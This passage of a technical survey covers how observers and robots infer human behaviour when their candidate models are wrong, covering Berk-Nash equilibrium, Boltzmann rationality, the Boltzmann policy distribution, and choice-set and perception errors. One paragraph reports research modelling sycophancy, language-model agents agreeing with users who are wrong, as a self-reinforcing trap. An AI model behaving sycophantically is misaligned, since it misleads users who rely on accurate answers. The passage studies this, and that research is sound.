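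For linear regression, Oelrich and colleagues prove that the evidence varies more between samples if the candidates approximate the truth in very different ways, are flexible in ways they don't share, or underestimate the variability in the data. A small set of widely separated candidates is therefore especially prone to overconfidence.

This complicates the advice from Albrecht and colleagues to choose types with little overlap. Distinct types are easier to tell apart when the right one is in the set, but when it is missing, they make the observer certain sooner without making it more correct. For the app, adding a policy with 50% left turns would reduce the smallest divergence from 0.311 to 0.020.

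### A predictable person whom the observer cannot predict

Candidates can match how often a person does something and still miss the pattern. Suppose the person strictly alternates between the river and the market, and the app considers two fixed rates, 50% and 70% left turns. After 40 mornings there are 20 left turns and 20 right turns. The likelihood ratio is

0.5⁴⁰ / (0.7²⁰ · 0.3²⁰) = (0.25 / 0.21)²⁰ ≈ 33

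With equal priors, the posterior odds favor the 50% policy by 33 to 1. This policy matches the long-run share of left turns exactly, but it gives each route a 50% chance every morning, even though yesterday's route completely determines today's. Its divergence from the person's actual policy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats per morning, the largest possible for a 50% forecast of two options.

Both candidates ignore order, so any other order of 20 left turns and 20 right turns would also give 33 to 1. The posterior is the same for this person as for someone who tosses a coin and gets 20 of each. If the set had included the policy of alternating and starting with left, the odds for that policy over the 50% policy would have been about a trillion to 1 after the same 40 mornings.

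Each morning depends on the one before, so results for independent observations don't apply. Shalizi replaces the divergence per observation with a divergence rate, the average divergence per action over a long record, and proves that the posterior concentrates where this rate is smallest. The proof mainly requires that each candidate's average log-likelihood, relative to the true policy's, converges as the record grows.

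Shalizi's example is a process that produces ones in runs of even length, separated by any number of zeros. A commuter who takes the train only on two-day tickets behaves like this. They ride for two days in a row on each ticket and may then buy another. Suppose each of the observer's candidate policies depends only on a fixed number of the most recent days. If the commuter took the train on all of those days, they don't show whether today is the first or second day of a ticket.

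No candidate with a fixed memory length matches the person's policy exactly, but candidates with longer memories come closer. If the set includes every length and the prior meets Shalizi's conditions, the candidates' divergence rates get arbitrarily close to zero and the predictions converge to the true probabilities, even though no candidate is correct. The app with two fixed rates has no such sequence of better candidates, so its predictions for the alternating person will be as inaccurate in the tenth year as in the first week.

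### Wrong sets that still let the observer finish its task

Wrong predictions do harm only if they change what the observer does. Suppose the app checks one route for closures each morning, picking the one it thinks the person is more likely to take. For the person who turns left 60% of the time, the app infers the 90% policy and correctly checks the river route. For the person who turns left 57% of the time, it infers the 20% policy and checks the market route, even though that person also takes the river route more often.

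Albrecht and colleagues use a matching task to show that a set that omits the other player's policy can be harmless or disastrous. The other player alternates between L and R, starting with L, and the agent has to match the player's action once. In one version, the agent considers two types, one that always chooses R and one that repeats L, R, R. Each type predicts only about half of the player's actions. But both correctly predict R in the second round, so the agent chooses R and completes the task by then, whatever its posterior.

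In another version, the only type in the set plays R, L, R, L. It alternates like the player, but one step out of phase. The agent expects to match the player each time but always chooses the opposite action, so it never completes the task. The first mismatch technically leaves the posterior undefined, but if the type has tiny probabilities in place of zeros, its posterior stays at 1. The out-of-phase type arguably describes the player better than either type in the harmless pair.

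Albrecht and colleagues call a set of policies critical if it can trap the agent in a group of states. In these states, some action looks promising and could in fact lead to completion, but the agent's choices keep it inside the group forever. Sets without such traps are uncritical.

One way to find out when a wrong set is good enough is to compare the agent with an ideal agent that always knows the other player's current and future types. Both receive a payoff of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The table lists the guarantees from weakest to strongest.

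| Guarantee | Sufficient condition |
| --- | --- |
| If the ideal agent can complete the task, the actual agent can too | The set is uncritical, and the actual agent takes only actions from which completion is truly possible |
| If the ideal agent is certain to complete the task, so is the actual agent | The set is uncritical, and the actual agent enters only states that the ideal agent might enter |
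| Both agents have the same probability of completing the task | The set is uncritical, and the actual agent takes only actions that the ideal agent might take |
| Both agents have the same probability of completing the task within any given number of steps | A probabilistic bisimulation exists between the two processes |

The third guarantee is exact only if the agents do not care how soon they finish. If they prefer to finish early, the two probabilities may differ, but they stay within the same bounds.

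A probabilistic bisimulation groups states so that whenever the ideal agent and the actual agent are in the same group, they have the same probability of moving next into any given group. Completed states may share a group only with other completed states. The agents may still take different actions and pass through different states.

For example, suppose a robot has to put away whichever of two cups the person leaves on the table. It wrongly expects the person to take the blue cup, so it waits beside the red one, while an ideal robot would wait beside the blue one. If a robot can reach either cup in one step from either position, the two waiting positions belong in the same group, because both robots finish at the same time despite the error about the person.

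Existing model-checking algorithms can efficiently verify whether a bisimulation exists. But the comparison requires the person's true types, so a designer can only run it against behaviours they have already recorded or imagined. It also covers only whether and when the task is completed, so a robot that finished on time but kept getting in the person's way would pass.

### When the observer's actions shape the evidence

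An observer that acts also influences which of the person's responses it sees. Esponda and Pouzo analyse agents who learn from the results of their own actions using a set of models that may all be wrong. They define a Berk-Nash equilibrium by two conditions:

- Each agent's strategy is optimal given its beliefs.
- Its beliefs give positive probability only to the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, where each situation counts in proportion to how often the agent's own strategy produces it.

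In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the agent's beliefs only have to be the best fit, within its set, to the data its own behaviour generates, whereas in an ordinary Nash equilibrium they must be correct. Every game in their framework has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium. They prove that if the agents' behaviour settles down, it settles into one, assuming the agents look only at immediate payoffs and believe their environment is unchanging.

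In one example, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then watches a second performance. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, and the feedback has no effect. But the instructor believes that the second performance will equal the first plus some effect of the feedback, and so does not account for the fact that a very good or bad performance is usually followed by a more ordinary one.

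Suppose the instructor begins by criticising every below-average performance and praising the rest. Criticised students then improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and praised students get worse by the same amount. The instructor concludes that criticism works and starts criticising some good performances too. A reputation penalty for unfair feedback limits how many. If the penalty is 2 for each standard deviation between the performance and the average, the instructor criticises about 81% of performances at equilibrium.

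At that point the instructor believes that criticism raises the next performance by about 0.33 standard deviations and that praise lowers it by about 1.43. These figures match the average changes exactly, so data from more students will only confirm them. A robot that offers help whenever its user is unusually slow could make the same mistake, because the user will tend to be faster afterwards with or without help. Adding models with other weights on the first performance would be enough to correct the instructor, who would then learn that both that weight and the effect of feedback are zero.

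The car in the previous section never learned how drivers react because it never edged towards the lane line. Exploration could have supplied that missing data. The instructor already sees plenty of both praise and criticism but is missing a model, and exploration cannot add one.

Actions can also produce evidence against the beliefs that led to them. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. Customers buy 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the seller earns 68 or 20. The seller assumes that sales follow a straight line, a − b · price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The correct values, a = 42 and b = 4, are outside the set.

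If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting line has a = 40 and b = 3. It correctly gives sales of 34 at that price, but it gives sales of 10 at a price of 10, which would earn 100. The seller therefore switches to 10 and sells only 2 units. The lines that fit this result make the low price look better, so the seller switches back. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 with probability 1/36, and believes that both prices earn about 67.

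*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies an extension of this theory to AI agents. It models sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, as the behaviour of an agent whose models cannot separate a user's approval from the accuracy of an answer. Agreeing produces feedback that supports the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs make agreeing the best choice. Depending on the rewards, the agent either stays sycophantic or cycles between behaviours.

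Xu and colleagues found the predicted patterns in experiments with six families of language models. They conclude that changing the rewards is often not enough and that developers should change which models of the world an agent can hold. Their analysis, which relies on a theorem from later work by Esponda and Pouzo, assumes that the agent's beliefs settle on the best-fitting models and that its actions become optimal given those beliefs. These assumptions considerably idealise how a language model behaves.

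A wrong set can also lead to the best possible action in equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo consider a worker whose tax rate rises with income but who believes that the rate on extra income is constant. If the worker's models make tax a fixed percentage of all income, the worker learns the average rate, which is lower than the rate on the next unit earned, and so puts in too much effort. If the models also allow for a fixed amount, the worker learns the correct expected rate on extra income at their current effort and chooses the right level of effort. This worker is still wrong about the tax on a much higher income, but that error has no effect until their circumstances change.

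## What goes wrong when a person's habits are treated as random mistakes?

The observer keeps expecting the person to drop a habit they show every day. Boltzmann rationality treats every departure from the best option as a random mistake, so an observer that already knows what the person wants learns nothing from seeing the same departure a hundred times.

Laidlaw and Dragan give the example of a commuter who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, and the observer knows that the commuter just wants to get to the office. The commuter takes route A four mornings in a row. On the fifth morning, a Boltzmann observer still predicts route B with high confidence, though anyone who had watched the commuter would expect route A.

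The Boltzmann observer would be right if the slips on the four mornings were random. Someone who misses a turning on Monday because their phone rang is no more likely to miss it on Tuesday. In systematic suboptimality, however, the same person repeats the same departure from the best behaviour. Laidlaw and Dragan list consistent biases, muscle memory and limited computing power among the causes, and cite psychological research on how consistently people behave in similar situations.

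### Why repetition tells a Boltzmann observer nothing

Over whole trajectories, the Boltzmann model is

P(τ) ∝ exp(β · Σ γᵗ · R(s_t, a_t))

where τ is a sequence of states and actions, R is the reward at each step and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. A single policy, called the maximum-entropy policy, produces exactly this distribution. The probability of a trajectory is therefore a product with one factor π(a_t | s_t) for each action and one factor for each change of state.

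To predict the next action, the observer divides the probability of the history with that action by the probability of the history without it. Every earlier factor appears in both and cancels, which leaves

P(a_t | s₁, a₁, …, s_t) = π(a_t | s_t)

The formula no longer includes the past actions. An observer that knows the reward and β has only one policy in its policy set, so that policy's posterior is 1 before the first morning and never changes.

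Including yesterday's route in the state doesn't help, because the maximum-entropy policy depends on the state only through the rewards still to come, and these are the same whichever way the person walked yesterday.

Estimating β from the person's behaviour helps only a little. Each morning the person takes route A, the estimate falls, but even at β = 0 the observer gives A no more than an even chance. A negative β would fit better but would describe someone who prefers the slower way everywhere. If the observer is unsure of the reward, repetition changes its predictions, but only because it concludes that the person wants something else, such as the view along route A.

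### Putting the exponential weight on policies

Laidlaw and Dragan keep the exponential formula but apply it to whole policies. Their Boltzmann policy distribution is

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

where J(π) is the total discounted reward that the person can expect from following π. The model describes a person who picks a policy once, with a noisy preference for good ones, and then sticks to it. The observer uses this distribution as its prior and updates it by Bayes' rule.

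Suppose there are only two routes. Route A takes 12 minutes and route B takes 10, and the reward for a walk is 20 minus the minutes, so the routes are worth 8 and 10. The observer considers two policies, "usually route A" and "usually route B", each of which takes the other route on 5% of mornings. Ignoring the small effect of these slips on the returns, the policies are also worth 8 and 10. With β at 1, the prior probability of "usually route A" is

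e⁸ / (e⁸ + e¹⁰) ≈ 0.12

Someone who usually takes route A is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely to take it on a given morning as someone who usually takes route B, so each morning on route A multiplies the odds in favor of "usually route A" over "usually route B" by 19.

| Mornings on route A | Odds of "usually route A" | Policy model: probability of A tomorrow | Trajectory model: probability of A tomorrow |
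| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.14 to 1 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 49 to 1 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 930 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 17,600 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

Both models initially predict route B with similar probabilities. But the trajectory model assigns the four mornings a probability of 0.12⁴, about 1 in 5,000, while the policy model assigns them about 1 in 10. The trajectory model also predicts this commuter's choices worse than a coin flip would. Its cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is 2.13 nats per morning, compared with 0.69 for the coin.

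The right value of β depends on how many future walks the returns cover. If they cover 100 equally important walks, they become 800 and 1,000. With β still at 1, the prior odds against "usually route A" are then e²⁰⁰ to 1, and the observer must see 68 mornings on route A before it considers that habit more likely. Reducing β to 0.01 restores the figures in the table.

### Computing with infinitely many policies

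A realistic task has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to generate them. The network receives the current state and a latent vector, a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and outputs a probability for each action. Each latent vector defines one complete policy, representing one possible person, because the same numbers influence the choices in every state.

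Training must make the distribution of generated policies match the Boltzmann policy distribution. Minimising the KL divergence between these distributions is equivalent to maximising β times the average return plus the entropy of the generated policies, which measures their variety. Without the entropy term, the network could produce the best policy every time, whatever the latent vector.

Reinforcement learning can raise the return, but there are too many dimensions to calculate the entropy directly. Laidlaw and Dragan estimate it with a second network, a discriminator, which takes ten states and actions from a policy and scores how likely they are to come from the generator rather than from a base distribution that ignores reward. If the discriminator is optimal, its average score on generated policies equals the KL divergence between the generator and the base distribution. The generator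 is therefore trained to get a high return while keeping that score low. Like other methods that train two networks against each other, this one is prone to instability.

The observer still has to work out which latent vectors fit the person it is watching. One method fits a separate bell curve to each number in the vector and adjusts the curves after every action. It is slow and can't represent a posterior with several peaks, such as "either always left or always right". The other method trains a transformer (the type of network behind language models) to predict each action from everything that came before, without computing a posterior. Laidlaw and Dragan train it on 50,000 policies drawn from the generator, with one recorded episode of each. To predict well, the transformer has to pick up a player's habits from their first moves.

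### Predicting simulated and real people

The first test is a small grid in which a simulated person carries apples from a tree to a basket, around an obstacle. Each person has a usual direction around it on the outward trip and on the return. A consistency value sets how often they go the usual way, from 0.5 (a random direction each time) to 1 (always the usual direction).

As expected, the policy distribution beat Boltzmann rationality by the most for consistent people. It also did better at 0.5, where there is no preferred direction to learn, because it had learned another habit. The simulated people always walked straight to the tree and straight back, but Boltzmann rationality kept allowing for a change of direction halfway.

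For real behaviour, Laidlaw and Dragan used recordings of pairs of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. Each recording lasts about three minutes, and the models had to predict every action from the ones before it. The comparison covered three kitchens and these models:

- a policy trained to play optimally with a copy of itself
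- Boltzmann rationality
- the policy distribution
- behaviour cloning, which learns to predict actions from recordings of other people in the same kitchen

Self-play and Boltzmann rationality were no more accurate than random guessing in any of the kitchens. With the transformer, the policy distribution was nearly as accurate as behaviour cloning, although it had been given no human play before the episode began. Players sometimes made the same poor move every time they reached a particular state. The policy distribution learned to predict this move, while Boltzmann rationality kept predicting a better one.

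Most of the players' recorded actions are "stay", so a model can score well just by giving "stay" a high probability. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore repeated the comparison without those actions. Boltzmann rationality then did better, so the finding that it is no better than chance partly reflects how often people stand still. It still did worse than the policy distribution and behaviour cloning. The policy distribution matched cloning on cross-entropy but had slightly lower accuracy.

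The same check shows that the reward matters. A transformer trained on random policies, with no reward information, initially seemed to rival the better models, but it predicted badly once the "stay" actions were excluded. To predict well, the observer therefore needed both to adapt to a person's actions and to have a prior that favoured policies that get soup delivered.

### Cooperating with a partner

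Better predictions help a robot only if they lead to better actions. Laidlaw and Dragan trained robot cooks with simulated partners drawn from each model, then scored them all with the same test partner. Robots trained with the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained with Boltzmann rationality, and nearly as well as those trained with a cloned human model, which requires much more human data.

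The robots in this test were paired with a model cloned from recordings they had not trained on, rather than with real people. Laidlaw and Dragan relied on earlier evidence that scores with such a partner correlate well with scores with real people. A clone of many pooled players may also lack the habits of any one of them. For example, if half the players always pass on the left and half always pass on the right, the clone passes on a random side.

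Robots with a memory of their partner's earlier actions could in principle adapt to them, yet they scored about the same as robots without one. This was the most surprising result, and Laidlaw and Dragan suspect the reason is that policies with memory were hard to train.

A later experiment with real partners is more encouraging. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) also represents strategies as latent vectors, but learns them from recordings of artificial agents instead of deriving them from a reward. It groups the vectors into clusters and trains a robot cook to respond to each cluster. During play, the robot uses each cluster to predict the partner's next action and shifts weight towards the clusters that predict well. After each step, it also returns a little weight to every cluster, so that none falls to zero and the robot can adapt if the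 partner changes strategy.

The researchers recruited 119 people to play a harder version of *Overcooked*, and teams with the adaptive robot scored significantly higher than teams with either of two other robots. One of these used the method from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), which trains against a similarly wide range of generated partners. The robots differed in training as well as in ability to adapt, so the human study doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting. A simulation came closer to isolating it. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode, a version of the adaptive robot that returned no weight to the other clusters kept its old belief and earned less in the second half.

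### What the policy distribution assumes

The observer has to know the reward, or at least be able to learn a simple one elsewhere. That is reasonable for a game with a score, but a robot in a home is often trying to find out what the reward is. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference too, but they leave this to future work. Making the reward function flexible enough to fit any behaviour would not solve the problem, because the method would then amount to imitation and need as much data.

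The person's policy also has to be fairly close to optimal. The exact formula gives every policy some weight, so enough evidence could in principle overcome a low prior probability. But the transformer learns from 50,000 sampled policies, and a habit with a prior probability of one in a million will most likely not be among them, which effectively puts a player with that habit outside the policy set.

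A third assumption concerns the base measure, the weighting of policies before reward comes in. Laidlaw and Dragan use a Dirichlet distribution in each state, with a concentration α that sets how random they expect people to be. Suppose the reward does not distinguish between two actions, and the person has chosen the first one k times out of n. The probability that they choose it next time is then

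(k + α) / (n + 2α)

After one observation, the predicted probability that the person repeats the action is 0.86 when α is 0.2 and 0.67 when α is 1. Setting α to 1 gives the same counting rule as the navigation app's continuous prior. Laidlaw and Dragan mostly set α to 0.2, which treats one action as strong evidence of a habit. In all three *Overcooked* kitchens, this setting predicted players better than an α of 1. An observer using it would at first mistake random choices for a habit.

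The base measure also treats states as independent, so in the exact distribution only the return can connect them. A person who starts to walk round the obstacle on the right will probably continue on the right, since turning back wastes time. But under the formula, keeping left in one corridor doesn't make a person more likely to keep left in a similar corridor elsewhere, unless the reward links the two.

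Finally, each policy depends only on the current state, so the alternating commuter from the previous section would still look like someone tossing a coin. Unlike in the trajectory model, adding yesterday's route to the state solves this, because the set of policies then includes alternating.

### Combining habits with planning

Laidlaw later took a different approach to modelling people. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps people construct houses in *Minecraft* without being told the design. They compared eight models of the human builder, none of which was a policy distribution, using data from five people over 18 episodes. The table shows one model of each kind, with the cross-entropy for people building alone.

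| Model of the builder | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | House completed after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning, approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 79% | 99% |
| Behaviour cloning | 1.89 | 9% | 41% |
| Behaviour cloning with planning | 1.98 | 26% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% |

The approximately Boltzmann-rational model predicted people's actions very badly and built about three times as much as they did in the first three minutes. Cloning predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind people's pace. Combining cloning with a search for actions that advance the building made predictions slightly less accurate but brought the pace close to that of real people. Laidlaw and colleagues used this combined model to train the assistant they later tested with people.

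They also found that a clone given the history predicted people better than one given only the current state. They suggest this is partly because a clone with the history can represent a mixture of people with different skill levels. It can then infer the type of builder from the early moves, much as the transformer does in *Overcooked*, but here the range of builders comes from recordings rather than a reward.

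*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) mentions a simpler way to combine the two as a possible extension. With some probability the person follows a fixed habitual policy, and otherwise they make a noisy choice based on value. If the commuter takes route A out of habit on 80% of mornings and makes a Boltzmann choice on the rest, with a 0.12 chance of choosing A, the overall probability of A is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.12, or about 0.82. The observer still needs to find out what the habit is.

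### Letting rationality vary

Other researchers keep the Boltzmann formula but replace its single coefficient, β. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods for inferring rewards require the designer to set one β, and a wrong value can bias what the observer learns or destroy the signal.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes β a function of the state, so that a person can be careful in one place and careless in another. Since β(s) multiplies the cost of each state along a trajectory, a low value adds randomness but also makes trajectories through that state more probable. Suppose β is 1 along route B and 0.5 along route A. The 10 minutes on route B then count as 10 and the 12 minutes on route A count as 6, which makes route A about 55 times as probable as route B. This captures the habit, but only by treating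 each minute of walking on route A as half a minute.

Data from one person cannot show whether they mind walking there less or are just bad at judging it. Lerner therefore assumes there are several people who share a reward but have different coefficients. The evidence so far is slight, because Lerner recovered known coefficients only from simulated agents in a small grid and did not run the planned comparison with the policy distribution on *Overcooked* data.

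*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) lets expertise vary by both person and state. In each state, a demonstrator acts optimally with a probability equal to their expertise there and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. The method estimates expertise by comparing people, and it outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, including robot control and chess endgames. But in this model, lower expertise only makes a person's actions more random. The best action is always at least as probable as any other, so the model can't represent someone who reliably takes route A.

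A follow-up, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024), gives each person a parameter β, which is higher when their choices are less random, and a persistent error ε in how they value things. A commuter who overrates route A by 5 points and has a high β will take it almost every day. However, the likelihood depends only on β · (θ + ε), where θ describes the true reward. An opposite change in everyone's ε can offset any change in θ, so the observer needs a further assumption about people's errors to separate the two.

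People can also neglect the same consideration repeatedly. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a user who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee. The user keeps the mug well away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. The paper gives each feature of the task its own coefficient. A coefficient of zero means that the user ignored the feature, so the user's behaviour provides no evidence about how much it matters to them.

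Merker and colleagues' robot discards what it inferred about the neglected features and asks the user to choose between pairs of movements that differ in them. In simulation, this improved the quality of the learned behaviour by an average of 13% after five questions, compared with a standard method that kept the original inferences. It also helped in a study with 12 people, in which the researchers told the robot which features the user had neglected. Asking users to concentrate on those features helped further, but some users disliked having to ignore the other features.

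## What if the person believes different things, sees different options or is still learning?

The observer tends to mistake a difference in beliefs, options or learning for a preference. The previous section described habits that make people choose badly, but a person can also choose sensibly and still follow a policy that the observer's model leaves out.

A commuter walks through the market nearly every morning, although the market route takes 12 minutes and the river route takes 10. They may believe the river route takes 15 minutes. They may never have noticed the river path, or they may have moved to the town last week and still be trying out routes. An observer that knows the true times and assumes the commuter does too will look for something attractive about the market.

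The observer makes the mistake when it turns reward functions into policies. To calculate Q(s, a), the value of an action, it has to assume where the action leads, what else the person could do and which state the person thinks they are in. It usually bases these assumptions on its own knowledge, and it also assumes that the person's policy stays the same.

### Different beliefs about how the world works

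Suppose the commuter loses one point per minute, has a β of 1 and believes that the river route takes 15 minutes. The river route is worth −15 to them and the market route −12, so they choose the market with probability 0.95. With the true times, that probability would be 0.12. An observer that uses the true times can only match the commuter's behaviour by adding a bonus of about 5 points for the market. It concludes that the commuter would walk five extra minutes to go that way, and it may start recommending detours. But the commuter would usually take the river route if someone told them how long it takes.

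Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat the person's beliefs as something to infer. They keep the Boltzmann formula, with β at 1, but calculate the values as

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

T is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and V(s′) = ln Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)) is the value of continuing from s′. Standard inverse reinforcement learning sets T to the real dynamics and searches for the reward R. Reddy and colleagues instead start with practice tasks for which they know R, and search for the T that makes the person's actions most probable. They then use this T, the person's internal dynamics model, to infer what the person wants in a new task.

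One practice task is not enough, because someone who walks towards a target would look just as sensible if they believed that every step takes them straight to it. Tasks with different targets rule this out, because a single T has to explain the behaviour in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting T so that the person can only confuse the effects of real actions, for example by thinking that the "left" button moves them down.

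One test of the method used simulated users in a 7×7 grid with 49 possible targets. Each user mixed up the four direction buttons but otherwise acted almost optimally. The inferred beliefs became more accurate with more practice tasks, and the users' beliefs were easier to recover if the mix-up was the same everywhere than if it varied from square to square. In another simulation, the user steered a moving point as if it had no inertia and kept overshooting the target. The method correctly recovered the user's belief that the point had no inertia.

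The grid experiment also tested reward inference. A standard method could not learn the reward from a user with mixed-up buttons when it used the real dynamics, but it succeeded when it used the inferred dynamics. Estimating the reward and the dynamics at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than inferring the dynamics first, so the practice tasks with known rewards were important.

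In the user study, 12 people played *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Each person played 45 episodes with assistance and 45 without. Unassisted players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The physics that best explained their actions ran slower than the real game. The assistant used this inferred physics to work out where the player expected the craft to go next, then fired whichever thrusters would take it there in the real game.

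With this assistance, players had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. They also took 84 actions per minute instead of 18. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their average agreement that they understood how to complete the task was already 6.42 without assistance, which supports the idea that they knew the goal but misjudged the physics.

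The study doesn't prove that the players held the inferred beliefs, because nobody can observe those directly. Assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help any player. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may instead know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to compute.

The method no longer assumes that the person knows how the world works, but the observer must know the real dynamics and what the person wants in the practice tasks. The person must also act almost optimally given their beliefs, and those beliefs must not change, so the model does not fit a player who gets better at the game.

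People can also be wrong about the current situation, for example if they think the river path is closed today when it is open. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Bayesian Theory of Mind, a framework from cognitive science that models people as planners who act on beliefs that may be false.

### Different options

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. A cheaper pack with more peanuts is on the same shelf, but the shopper doesn't notice it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

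The mistake changes only the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which sums over the available options. The sum should run over C_H, the set of options the person considered, but the robot uses C_R, the set it thinks they considered. If the shopper saw only one pack, the probability of choosing it is 1 under every reward function, so the purchase contains no information about what they like. A robot that thinks they saw several packs could still infer a preference from it.

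A small gridworld shows how much a robot's inference depends on which paths it assumes the person considered. Suppose a person shows the robot a path across a grid with some lava in it. They dislike lava, but they have noticed only two paths, which cross 5 and 6 squares of it, so they demonstrate the path with 5. Before the demonstration, the robot considers it equally likely that each square of lava is worth −1, 0 or +1 to the person, and β is 1. The table gives the robot's posterior under four assumptions about which paths the person considered.

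| Lava squares on the paths in the robot's set | Dislikes lava | Indifferent | Likes lava |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 6 (correct) | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 5, 6, 9 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 5, 6, 0 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.74 |

Adding a path worse than the demonstrated one to the robot's set of options makes the robot more confident of the truth here. Adding a lava-free path that the person never noticed makes the robot infer that the person probably doesn't care about lava. If the robot also overlooks the path with 6 squares, the demonstrated path is the worst one in its set, so the robot concludes that the person likes lava.

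Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in a grid where time was also penalized. Their simulated person had noticed only two poor paths and demonstrated the one with slightly less lava. One robot assumed the person had chosen from these two paths and some better ones. It correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, but wrongly inferred that they liked long paths. Another robot assumed that all the alternatives to the demonstrated path were shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted a long path with a lot of lava.

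To compare such errors, Freedman and colleagues classified them by how the two sets overlap and by whether the person considered the best option in either set. For each class, they generated 24 cases across four 20×20 grids. They measured regret, the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong set instead of the person's actual set. Regret is negative when the wrong set helped.

| Did the person consider the best option? | How the robot's set differs from the person's | Mean regret |
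| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | It omits some options | 0.04 |
| Yes | It adds some options | −0.04 |
| Yes | It omits some and adds others | −0.001 |
| No | It adds some options | 0.228 |
| No | It omits some and adds others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so in many cases the error made no difference to what the robot did. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very large regret, the worst being 24.7.

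The values 0.04 and −0.04 differ only in sign because of a theorem. If the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the person's set with the robot's reverses the sign of the regret. Expected regret is therefore zero if the two arrangements are equally likely. This holds only on average, and real errors are unlikely to be so balanced. A designer with a complete map will often include paths that a person has missed, but will less often omit one the person knows.

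In another test, Freedman and colleagues gave the simulated person a more realistic bias. The person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot's set also contained a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This one extra path led to a regret of 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards giving the robot a large set of options, since this makes the worst class less likely. The suggestion assumes that the person noticed the best option. In the peanut example, the robot is misled because its set is too large. A robot could also ask people which options they considered, but the paper leaves this to future work.

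### Different perception

A driver who pulls out in front of another car may not have seen it, or may have seen it and misjudged the gap. A warning light would help in the first case, while in the second the driver needs practice. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues built the Generative Error Model to tell these causes apart (*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, 2021).

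The model describes each state as a list of features. A vector b marks the features that the person cannot see, which are their blind spots. The person fills in each hidden feature with some assumed value, which gives an imagined state ŝ. They then take the best action for ŝ with probability 1 − η and a random action with probability η. The observer infers the blind spots and the noise together:

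P(b, η | D) ∝ P(b) · P(η) · Π Σ P(ŝ | s, b) · π*(a | ŝ, η)

D is the record of the person's behaviour, and π* is the optimal policy with the noise added. The product is over the observed actions, and the sum is over the states the person might have imagined. A blind spot causes mistakes only where the hidden feature matters, while noise causes them everywhere.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues first tested the model on a simulated agent in a 10×10 grid. The agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones, but it could not see colour and treated every object as green. It also acted at random 10% of the time. After 100 observations, the model gave a probability of 70% to the correct answer, that colour was the only blind spot. However, it overestimated how often the agent acted at random, at 40% instead of 10%. Fixing this rate at 1% gave worse results. When the agent acted at random 30% of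 the time, the version with the fixed rate attributed random actions to blind spots the agent did not have.

The second test used people in a mock kitchen. They had two minutes to memorise three recipes, then made 25 dishes from memory, with a one-minute reminder after every five. The researchers made the salt and sugar indistinguishable. About 24% of the recorded actions were errors. Salt and sugar accounted for 7 percentage points, and forgetting, carelessness and other causes accounted for 17. The model had to identify which ingredient locations a participant could not make out, allowing for up to three. It found exactly the right pair about 30% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess.

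This remedy requires an observer that knows the true state, the best action in every state and which of the person's actions were errors. Such an observer already knows the person's goals, so the method cannot by itself discover them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also warn that the same data may fit either a blind spot with little noise or a lot of noise with no blind spot, in which case the choice between them depends on the prior.

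People also overlook things that are in plain view. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans using only some of the objects on the road. The probability that the driver pays attention to the set of objects C is

P(C | s) ∝ exp(V(s, π_C) − |C| + H(s, C))
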